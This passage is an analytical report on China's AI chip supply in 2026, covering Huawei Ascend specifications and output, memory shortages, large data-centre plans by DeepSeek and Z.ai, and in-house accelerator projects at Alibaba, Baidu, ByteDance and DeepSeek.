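The same report shows that the effect of chips is hard to isolate. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), another Beijing developer, planned to release its 3-trillion-parameter model GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source blamed this partly on better defences against distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. The new computing restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but they took effect too late to explain the original delay.

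### What the companies train on

The strongest evidence comes from the developers' own technical reports, which are getting old. DeepSeek stated in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and Moonshot stated in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on a cluster of H800s. DeepSeek's cluster had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million by the US measure, so a foreign data centre would now need a licence to provide it, even though V3 was known as an economical model.

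For more recent training, press reports have to fill in, and they mostly show what hardware a company can reach:

- **DeepSeek** is building a data centre with more than 100,000 Huawei chips, according to Song, and plans a site of about 1 gigawatt in Inner Mongolia. Neither project shows what it used for its current models.
- **Moonshot** trains on rented machines, many of them abroad, if the anonymous accounts are right.
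- **Alibaba** has used Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor, which a company called Speedmatrix operated on its behalf, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. It also makes its own accelerators.
- **ByteDance** has received some H200s and has sought leases abroad. It hopes to begin mass production of its own chip in 2027.

Every one of these companies, including the two with their own chip projects, has used Nvidia hardware or tried to obtain more of it. This evidence shows a consistent preference for Nvidia, though it doesn't prove that a particular model ran on a particular chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that export controls reduced the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips to practically nothing. That can be true of official sales while Chinese companies still use workstation cards, older stock and rented machines.

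Liang Wenfeng's complaint to investors in July 2026 helps explain the preference. According to Liu's paraphrase of the meeting, Liang called computing power the biggest problem in AI today, but his reported remarks did not single out US chips. A company that short of computing power needs whatever accelerators it can get in quantity, and will readily buy Chinese ones if they perform well enough.

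## Can Chinese-made chips fill the gap?

Chinese-made accelerators can fill part of the gap, and they suit inference better than you would expect from their arithmetic speeds. But Chinese factories can't make enough of them, and a shortage of fast memory will probably limit output through 2027 and beyond.

Whether Chinese-made chips can fill the gap over the next year or so depends mostly on Huawei, by far the largest supplier. Its expected output for 2026 is more than five times Cambricon's, according to Song Tae-seop's figures. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that both companies were likely to gain market share as Nvidia retreated. Hygon and Moore Threads also sell accelerators, but Song's breakdown of output doesn't list either separately.

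### The Ascend 950 and the Nvidia chips it could replace

Huawei's newest accelerators, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, have the same processor but different memory. The PR went into mass production in early 2026 and is meant for prefill. The DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has faster memory for training and for decode, the stage of inference in which a model generates its answer.

The table compares Huawei's announced specifications, as reported in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and by TrendForce, with Nvidia's published figures. FP8 and FP4 are eight-bit and four-bit number formats. Chips calculate faster but less precisely with shorter numbers. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second.

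| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| FP4 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 2 | 2 | none | none | 13.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 | 96 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Links to other chips, both directions (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 950 has roughly half the FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In FP4, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the FP4 ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. That estimate seems to compare Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, at 35 PFLOPS with the 950 at 2 PFLOPS. The Ascend 960 should go on sale in 2027 with twice the 950's speed, which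 would bring the ratio closer to 9.

Chinese companies can't legally install a B300 in China, so the H200 and H20 are more useful comparisons. The 950DT has half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth, and its arithmetic speed is more than three times the H20's.

The products Huawei lists are weaker than the ones it announced. Huawei rates a liquid-cooled cabinet of 64 950DT chips at 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8, or 0.92 per chip, and an air-cooled server with eight at 6.43 PFLOPS, or 0.80 per chip. In both, each chip has 96 GB of memory instead of the announced 144 GB. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei is using shorter memory stacks, which are easier for Chinese manufacturers to make.

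Power consumption is a clearer weakness. Huawei's eight-chip server draws up to 14.5 kilowatts, while Nvidia rates its server with eight H200s at up to 10.2. Huawei's server needs about 3.5 times as much power for the same amount of FP8 arithmetic, but only 1.7 times as much for the same memory bandwidth.

Huawei advertised the Atlas 350, a card that uses its 950PR chip, as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in FP4, a 4-bit number format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* points out that the H20 has no native FP4 support, so nobody can check the ratio. The H20 also has 2.5 times the 950PR's memory bandwidth, which usually matters more than computing speed when a model is generating answers.

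### Why memory bandwidth limits inference

During decode, a model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a chip holds 80 GB of parameters and needs all of them for every token. A 950DT can read 80 GB in 20 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens per second. The limit is 60 on an H200 and 20 on a 950PR, and faster arithmetic wouldn't raise any of these limits.

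Operators get more from each reading by serving many users together, because the chip can apply a parameter to every user's token once it has fetched it. Let the model have *P* parameters of one byte each, and let the chip work on a batch of *B* tokens. The arithmetic takes about 2*PB* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter and token, while the memory has to deliver *P* bytes however large the batch is. If the chip performs *F* operations per second and reads *W* bytes per second, the two jobs take equally long when

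2*PB*/*F* = *P*/*W*, or *B* = *F*/(2*W*).

Memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed until the batch reaches a certain size, after which arithmetic does. That size is about 206 tokens for the H200, 115 for the 950DT as sold in the cabinet and 313 for the 950PR. The 950DT should run at 83% of the H200's speed with a batch of 100, but at 46% with a batch of 1,000. How two chips compare can therefore depend heavily on how busy the service is.

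The formula leaves out the stored results of each conversation, which the chip must also read. Users can't generally share these, so long chats make the service depend even more on bandwidth.

Prefill is different because the whole prompt is available from the start. A prompt of several thousand tokens acts as a large batch, so speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. Huawei could therefore give the 950PR slower memory. Huawei markets it as its own kind of HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory common in phones. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the 910C, from the previous Ascend generation, which is twice that of the 950PR.

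### How a supernode makes up for weak chips

A supernode is a group of accelerators linked so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Nvidia also builds supernodes, but Huawei makes larger ones and relies on them more.

Engineers first divide the model across chips, because a large one doesn't fit on a single chip. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 GB, so it needs at least 21 chips with 96 GB each. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that sorts most of the parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Each chip can store a few experts. When a token needs an expert on another chip, the software sends the token's intermediate results to that chip, which runs the expert and sends back the output. This repeats in many layers of the model.

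All the chips can read their own memory at the same time, so their bandwidths add up, as do their memory capacities and arithmetic speeds. But the chips must communicate constantly, and with ordinary network links they would be idle much of the time. According to Epoch AI, most of the messages are tiny, so the rate at which a chip can send and receive them matters more than the bandwidth of any one link.

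Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system tries to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. Each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell GPU's performance, but CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the system's performance at 300 PFLOPS in the 16-bit format BF16, almost double that of the NVL72, and its memory at 3.6 times the NVL72's.

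The newer 950DT cabinet shows the trade-off in more detail. The table divides its published totals by the specifications of one H200.

| | One cabinet of 64 950DTs | H200s needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 58.8 PFLOPS | 30 |
| Memory capacity | 6,144 GB | 44 |
| Memory bandwidth | 256 TB/s | 53 |

Huawei's cabinet matches about 30 H200s for long prompts or training, which depend on arithmetic, and up to 53 for writing many answers in small batches. It draws around 100 kilowatts. By Nvidia's maximum server rating, 30 H200s would draw 38 kilowatts and 53 would draw 68, so the cabinet uses roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times as much power for equivalent work. These are peak figures, and software determines how much of the peak a company gets.

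Huawei's product page lists the system at up to 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, but the announced version is much larger. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* describes more than 8,000 chips in 128 cabinets, occupying 1,000 square metres and due in the fourth quarter of 2026. At 100 kilowatts per cabinet, the chip cabinets alone would draw nearly 13 megawatts.

Networking becomes harder at that size. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, every chip can send data at full speed at once without congestion. Huawei managed the same with 384 chips, but Epoch AI says it can't do so with 8,192. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups through a further layer of switches. Chips in the same rack communicate quickly, but data going to the far end of the system crosses shared links that may be congested. The advertised link speed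 is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast data reaches distant chips.

The links between racks are optical and need many parts. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* describes a Huawei design for 4,096 chips that would need 48,000 ordinary optical modules, nearly 12 per chip. Huawei plans to replace these modules with 5,500 larger units of its own.

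More parts also mean more breakdowns. Suppose a chip with its links fails once every five years on average. A group of 72 will have a failure about every 25 days, and a group of 8,192 about every five hours. Huawei has built in spare optical paths and automatic recovery of broken links, so a fault need not stop the whole machine. Engineers still have to find and replace the failed parts, and each fault can do more damage to a training run that uses all the chips together than to a service answering separate requests.

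The supernode is Huawei's most convincing answer to Nvidia, though only a partial one. It combines many modest chips into a capable machine, but this quickly uses up Huawei's limited chip supply.

### Making the processors

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes most of the processor dies for the Ascend 950. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 950 contains two for computation. To make them, SMIC uses lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but export controls keep them out of China, so SMIC has to use older machines with 193-nanometre light.

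Those machines can still produce fine patterns if SMIC splits a layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, slightly offset. Each extra pass takes more machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this two-to-one lead through 2030.

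Huawei lacks a denser process that would let it fit more arithmetic units into each chip, so it has to use more silicon. That makes yield, the share of dies that work, a problem. If defects fall at random on a wafer with density *D*, the yield of dies with area *A* is roughly e^(−*DA*), which falls exponentially as dies get larger.

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. Applying the formula to Huawei's accelerators gives a yield of about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. A wafer would provide more than three times as many good dies for the 950 as for the 910C. The 70% is an assumption, and chip designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so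 the real yields may be higher. But the calculation explains why Huawei gave its new flagship smaller dies than the old one.

Accelerators also compete with phone chips for SMIC's production lines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* noted that poor yields on large dies made small phone processors the better business. By July 2026, SMIC's 7-nanometre-class N+2 process was already running at more than 93% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*.

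### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Memory is a tighter limit than processors for now. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thinned memory dies that are stacked, joined by vertical connections and placed right next to the processor. Nvidia's three HBM suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. US rules have blocked HBM sales to China since around the start of 2025.

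Chinese firms saw the ban coming and bought about 13 million memory stacks beforehand. Huawei has been drawing on this stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained foreign processor dies. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the controls. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Many of the Chinese-designed accelerators now in use are therefore made largely from foreign parts, and Huawei can't count on getting more of those parts.

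China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory manufacturer, with a little from the smaller XMC. Epoch AI estimates that the two can supply enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reports that no Chinese company is making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei ships memory without naming the supplier.

The two accounts could both be true. 240,000 chips with four stacks each need under a million stacks, less than a tenth of the old stockpile, and an industry observer might not call that volume production. But if Downing means that CXMT is making only trial quantities, Huawei either made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI thinks or got the memory elsewhere.

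### Production in 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's middle estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, and Song's figure is 1.6 million. Epoch AI works out the make-up of its total from the available memory.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
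| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

So half of the output is a chip for prefill, and a third depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI says the smuggling estimate is the weakest part of its analysis, because it inferred the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

The 1.5 million chips can do about as much arithmetic as 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's output in 2026, and no more than 6% even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range. But Nvidia supplies the whole world, so this percentage exaggerates how far Huawei is from meeting Chinese needs. A better comparison is with the 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. If all of them are H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic, they have about two-thirds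 of the arithmetic capacity of everything Huawei will make this year.

Forecasts for 2027 are rougher. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027. It allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 70% as Cambricon and others buy more. On these assumptions, if production rises steadily and yields stay the same, Huawei would have three and a half to four times as much Chinese HBM for its 2027 chips as for its 2026 ones, enough for 800,000 to 1 million chips with 96 GB each.

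Huawei will probably not build that many, because its next generation needs more memory. The figures it first announced for the Ascend 960 imply 288 GB per chip, which would reduce the number to about 300,000. Prefill chips without HBM would add to that total, as would better yields or more smuggling. But growth in Chinese memory production must first replace the exhausted stockpile, which supported well over a third of Huawei's computing power in 2026. National demand is expected to exceed 10 million chips in 2027, so Huawei is unlikely to close the gap that year.

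At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved the release of the training version of the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand. The earlier release gives customers a better chip sooner, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory.

### Two large data centres

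The number of chips a company announces can differ greatly from the number in use. The company has to finish the building and its power supply, receive and install the chips, and then get them running reliably. The two largest known projects by Chinese model developers are at different stages of this process.

Z.ai had finished building a data centre of about 1 gigawatt and switched on part of it by 20 July 2026, Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg also reported that the site, where the company trains its GLM models, uses only Chinese chips. Z.ai has good reason to buy Chinese chips because the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, cutting off its legal access to Nvidia's products.

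The report relied on one unnamed person, and neither the chips' supplier nor their number is public. An Gwang-seop, a Korean academic, sees the site as a sign that China can now keep going without US chips, but cautions that the source is anonymous and the site is only partly operating.

The site can't have been close to full. At 100 kilowatts for each cabinet of 64 chips, a gigawatt of electricity would power 640,000 of Huawei's 950DTs. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's total output in 2026, and close to the roughly 812,000 AI chips of all kinds that Huawei shipped in 2025. In October Song described Z.ai as still building a data centre with more than 100,000 Huawei chips. If this is the same site, the chips would use about a sixth of its power. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) adds that the company runs several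 other clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, which are firmer evidence of working capacity.

DeepSeek's project is at an earlier stage. Bloomberg reported on 4 September 2026 that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* places the site in Ulanqab and says it could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plan to train models on them.

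Based on the specifications of Huawei's cabinet, the cluster, if completed, will equal about 74,000 H200s in arithmetic and 133,000 in memory bandwidth. DeepSeek wants it for inference, so the bandwidth figure may be the better estimate for much of the work. The chips would draw about 250 megawatts, a quarter of the site's planned gigawatt. Han Jeong-ho of ZDNet Korea notes that nobody outside the project knows which chips will use the rest.

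The plan is also ten times as large as DeepSeek's known supply of Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors, in which Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs. At that ratio, 160,000 Huawei accelerators would be equivalent to about 40,000 of the Nvidia GPUs. The transcript is second-hand, and DeepSeek may not have received all the chips it was allocated, but a stock of this size would help explain why the company had to limit free users in November.

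Huawei may need more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's order of 160,000 chips. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* cites Bloomberg's estimate that memory shortages could limit 950DT output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 320,000. DeepSeek would need half of that, while Huawei also has to supply other Chinese customers and wants to export a few chips.

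### What DeepSeek's money can buy

DeepSeek's October funding round gave it the money for such a project. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that the company doubled its target during the talks, from 50 billion yuan to about 100 billion, to pay for model training, computing infrastructure and staff. It reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion). DeepSeek hadn't published the details by 20 November, but official registration records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom as investors.

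Huawei hasn't published a price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 per chip, so 160,000 would cost $3.2 billion, or a fifth of the money raised. Buildings, networking and power equipment would add substantially to the cost, but DeepSeek could probably afford a much larger order. Han reports that DeepSeek wanted a larger order and that it has asked the Chinese government to help it get Huawei's chips sooner.

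## Can AI companies design their own chips?

Large Chinese companies can design their own chips. Alibaba and Baidu already do, and together they have shipped hundreds of thousands of accelerators. ByteDance has had a chip team since 2019 but no confirmed success, and DeepSeek began its project only in 2025. A company with its own design no longer has to wait for Huawei to allocate it chips, but it still needs a foundry, memory and packaging, all of which are scarce in China.

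### Why a model developer would want its own chip

One reason is to avoid paying a supplier's margin. If a design costs *F* to develop, and each chip costs *s* less to make than a comparable one costs to buy, the company breaks even after

*N* = *F*/*s* chips.

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. If DeepSeek could have a similar chip made for $10,000, it would save $10,000 per chip. Huxiu's *DeepSeek自研AI推理芯片* (2026), a commentary on the project, puts development at more than $400 million, which DeepSeek would recover after about 40,000 chips. But a competitive chip typically takes years and billions of dollars to develop, according to the Reuters report in Calcalist's *DeepSeek moves beyond AI models with custom chip project*. If development cost $2 billion, DeepSeek would need 200,000 chips to break even.

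In July 2026, before DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Huawei chips became public, Huxiu doubted that DeepSeek's own inference clusters could cover the cost of developing a chip, because the company has no cloud business to share it. If DeepSeek made 160,000 chips itself and saved $10,000 on each, as assumed above, it would save $1.6 billion. That would repay a development cost of $400 million four times over, but not one of $2 billion. The $10,000 saving is only an illustration, and each new generation of chips needs more development money.

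A company can also fit the chip to its models. DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, cut the memory needed for a conversation's stored results by more than 90%. But Nvidia had designed its GPUs' caches for conventional models, so V2 could not run on them at full speed. When DeepSeek trained V3, about a sixth of its H800s' computing power sat idle while data moved. DeepSeek also invented a compact number format, LogFMT, but the H800 had no circuits for it, and converting numbers in software added 50–100% overhead. In June 2025 DeepSeek published a paper that listed such problems and suggested hardware changes.

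Chip allocation matters too. Huawei has about half of China's AI chip market, so most companies that give up Nvidia end up waiting for Huawei's chips. Wency Chen (2026) reports in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models* that Z.AI has also held early talks with Chinese chip designers about a processor for its models. Analysts and industry insiders in the article see lower running costs as a main attraction and the large upfront investment as the main risk.

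### From a design to volume production

Engineers first decide which calculations the chip should do fastest, which number formats it needs and how much memory to attach. They describe the circuits in code, simulate them to find mistakes, and use design software to turn the code into a pattern for each layer of the chip. Then they send the patterns to a foundry, a step called tape-out.

The foundry makes a small batch of samples for the engineers to test. If they find a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and pay for another batch. Once the samples work, a packaging company mounts the processor and its memory on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that connects them to the rest of the server. The foundry can then increase production, although many of the first dies are usually faulty.

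A chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to go from final design to volume production, according to 鲍's *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The design work before that can take much longer. According to Huxiu, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, started in 2018 with nearly 300 people covering every stage of the process, but took almost eight years and three product generations to reach large-scale shipments.

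### How far four companies have got

| Company | Chip | Purpose | Stage in early December 2026 | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Zhenwu series | Training and inference | In use | 560,000 shipped by May 2026 |
| Baidu | Kunlun P800 | Training and inference | In use | About 116,000 Kunlun chips shipped in 2025 |
| Baidu | Kunlun M100 | Inference | Nearly ready for mass production | No public figure |
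| ByteDance | SeedChip | Inference | Taped out, with a successor in development | At least 100,000 planned for 2026, none confirmed |
| DeepSeek | Unnamed | Inference | Early development | None |

#### Alibaba

T-Head itself announced the figure of 560,000 at an Alibaba event in May, TrendForce reported. Alibaba had put deliveries at 470,000 as of February, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba’s T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline* (2026). The difference implies about 30,000 chips a month.

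That rate casts some doubt on the forecast, cited by Song Tae-seop, that Alibaba and Baidu would together produce about 1 million chips in 2026. At 30,000 a month, T-Head would ship 360,000 in the year, and Baidu would have to supply the other 640,000, more than five times its 2025 shipments. Unless production has risen sharply since May, the forecast is too high.

Alibaba is an important customer of T-Head, its own chip designer. By May it had installed more than 100,000 Zhenwu cards on its public cloud, where over 30 carmakers and self-driving companies were using them for development, according to *T-Head's Self-Developed AI Chips Gain Traction in Auto Industry* (2026). T-Head has an advantage over an independent chip designer because Alibaba can buy its early chips, fix their problems in its own data centres and rent them out by the hour.

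TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November that the company was using T-Head's chips to train the next model in its Qwen series, as well as for inference. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Wu expected the chips to "fully support" training on the largest scale by the first quarter of 2027, which suggests that they couldn't yet do so. Neither report gives the share of Qwen's training that runs on these chips.

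Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that T-Head applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September, which gives Alibaba a reason to promote it. But a listed company takes a legal risk if its chief executive misleads investors, so Wu's statement is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of other companies' training.

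T-Head's next chip, the V900, has a demanding schedule. In May T-Head planned to release it in the third quarter of 2027, but EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) reports that the company has brought this forward to the first quarter. TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) reports that Wu said in August that T-Head's "second-generation" chip would tape out in the second half of 2026. He was probably referring to the V900, the second of three chips on the roadmap he later gave investors. If so, T-Head has allowed at most nine months between tape-out and mass production, which leaves little time to correct a serious fault.

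#### Baidu

Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, introduced the P800 in 2024, and Baidu switched on a cluster of 32,000 of them in April 2025. The P800 has the same amount of memory as Nvidia's H20, 96 GB, and is more than twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. ifeng's *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026) cites the research firm IDC for Kunlunxin's 2025 shipments. IDC puts T-Head's shipments that year at 265,000 chips. Together, the two companies supplied just under a tenth of the roughly 4 million accelerators shipped in China.

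Kunlunxin first showed the M100 in July 2026. Baidu expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to Yicai's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). The M100 reportedly relies on an all-Chinese supply chain and has slightly less memory than the H20, the Nvidia chip it competes with. The M300, a chip for training and inference, is due in early 2027.

Kunlunxin is also planning a Hong Kong listing, and it has asked prospective investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as their shares. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributes this to The Information, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. If the report is true, Kunlunxin may be having trouble finding buyers even during a shortage, perhaps because customers would have to adapt their software. Or it may be using demand for its shares to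 win customers. Either way, orders on these terms would be weak evidence that companies want the chips themselves.

#### ByteDance

Reports about ByteDance's chip are inconsistent. In February 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Republic World (2026), that the company was discussing manufacturing with Samsung and wanted at least 100,000 inference chips that year, rising to as many as 350,000. ByteDance called the information inaccurate but didn't elaborate. At the end of June, 鲍 wrote that early chips had already entered volume deployment.

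The Chinese outlet LatePost was less favourable in November, reporting that ByteDance had modelled its accelerator on Google's Tensor Processing Units and taped it out in 2026, but that the chip performed below expectations. Shi Yunfeng, who led the team, had resigned, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). The June account may describe different chips, since ByteDance also designs video and networking processors. But LatePost's report is more recent and more specific, so ByteDance probably doesn't yet have a chip it wants in large numbers.

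ByteDance reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX (Charlene Chen, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, June 2026). ByteDance had difficulties even with more than 500 people working on its own AI chips, which is a warning for smaller developers.

#### DeepSeek

Reuters revealed DeepSeek's chip project on 7 July 2026, citing three unnamed people. DeepSeek had been talking to chip design firms, foundries and memory suppliers, and one of the people said development had begun about a year earlier. DeepSeek declined to comment.

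Reports agree that DeepSeek's chip project is at an early stage. Huxiu concludes that the company has hardly started the core design work, partly because none of its 33 related job advertisements was for a chip designer. The advertisements are weak evidence, since Reuters and the South China Morning Post both reported that DeepSeek was recruiting chip engineers without advertising. Even if DeepSeek finished its design at the end of 2026, volume production would usually take another 18 to 24 months. That would put it in the second half of 2028, too late to help with the shortage behind November's usage limits.

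### A new design does not bring a new factory

The number of tokens a country can produce with newly made chips is roughly

wafers × working chips per wafer × tokens per chip.

A new design can improve the last two terms, but the number of wafers depends on the foundries. If SMIC's advanced lines are full and Alibaba gets a thousand more wafers, Huawei or another customer gets a thousand fewer. Alibaba then depends less on Huawei, but China as a whole has no more wafers than before. China's total computing power may even fall for a while, because a newcomer's first chip is likely to be worse than the chip an established supplier could have made with the same wafers.

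In the long run, large orders for chips designed in-house could persuade foundries and memory manufacturers to expand, as far as export controls on chipmaking equipment allow.

Manufacturing abroad would add supply, but the US government restricts Chinese chip designers' access to the most advanced foreign foundries. The option still appeals to ByteDance, whose talks with Samsung covered memory as well as manufacturing. ByteDance is also working with the US company Qualcomm on a server CPU, the general-purpose processor that works alongside accelerators, partly because Qualcomm has more influence over production capacity at TSMC. The CPU may reduce ByteDance's dependence on Intel and AMD, but it makes ByteDance dependent on another US company.

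Chinese companies also rely on foreign software to design chips. Most of the leading programs come from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Germany's Siemens. In mid-2025 the US government restricted their sale to China for several weeks.

Even substrates are scarce, and Huawei's chip division, Hygon and ByteDance are all trying to secure them, according to *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026). ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030, almost as much as DeepSeek raised in its October funding round.

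The M100 would go furthest towards independence if its supply chain really is all Chinese. But Kunlunxin would then probably have to compete with Huawei for CXMT's small output of HBM. Alibaba doesn't expect to become self-sufficient either. Wu said T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, and its flagship products would go first to model development and close partners. Alibaba will buy more chips from other makers for inference.

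### Can a specialised chip get more from the same silicon?

A better in-house design could plausibly produce more tokens from each wafer, but there are few public figures to confirm this. T-Head advertises the V900 as three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890, but this is weak evidence of better efficiency unless the two chips use similar amounts of silicon and memory. The V900 has 216 GB of memory, more than twice as much as T-Head's earlier 810E.

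DeepSeek's experience with V3 suggests roughly how much a better-suited chip could help. If a sixth of the H800s' computing power was idle, a chip that eliminated all the waste would be at most 1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2 times as fast. The one-sixth figure comes from training, and inference may waste more or less. Good software can also recover much of the loss on an existing chip. *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has tuned one important prefill routine to reach about 98.5% of the Ascend 950's peak speed.

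Leaving out circuits that inference doesn't need could save more. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, cutting a 400-square-millimetre die by a quarter would raise the yield from about 35% to 46%. A third more dies would also fit on each wafer, so each wafer would produce roughly 70% more working dies. But each die would still need scarce memory, and the same bandwidth limit would apply when it generated answers.

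Storing parameters in half as many bits would ease both memory problems, if the model remained accurate. A company doesn't need its own chip for that, because Huawei's Ascend 950 already supports 4-bit numbers.

Developers can also persuade existing suppliers to adapt. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1 with a number format called UE8M0, and 15 Chinese chip companies, including Moore Threads, added support for it. DeepSeek gained this support without paying to develop a chip. Huxiu reports efficiency gains of more than 300% in some uses but doesn't give a baseline.

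## Can models be trained and run without Nvidia's software?

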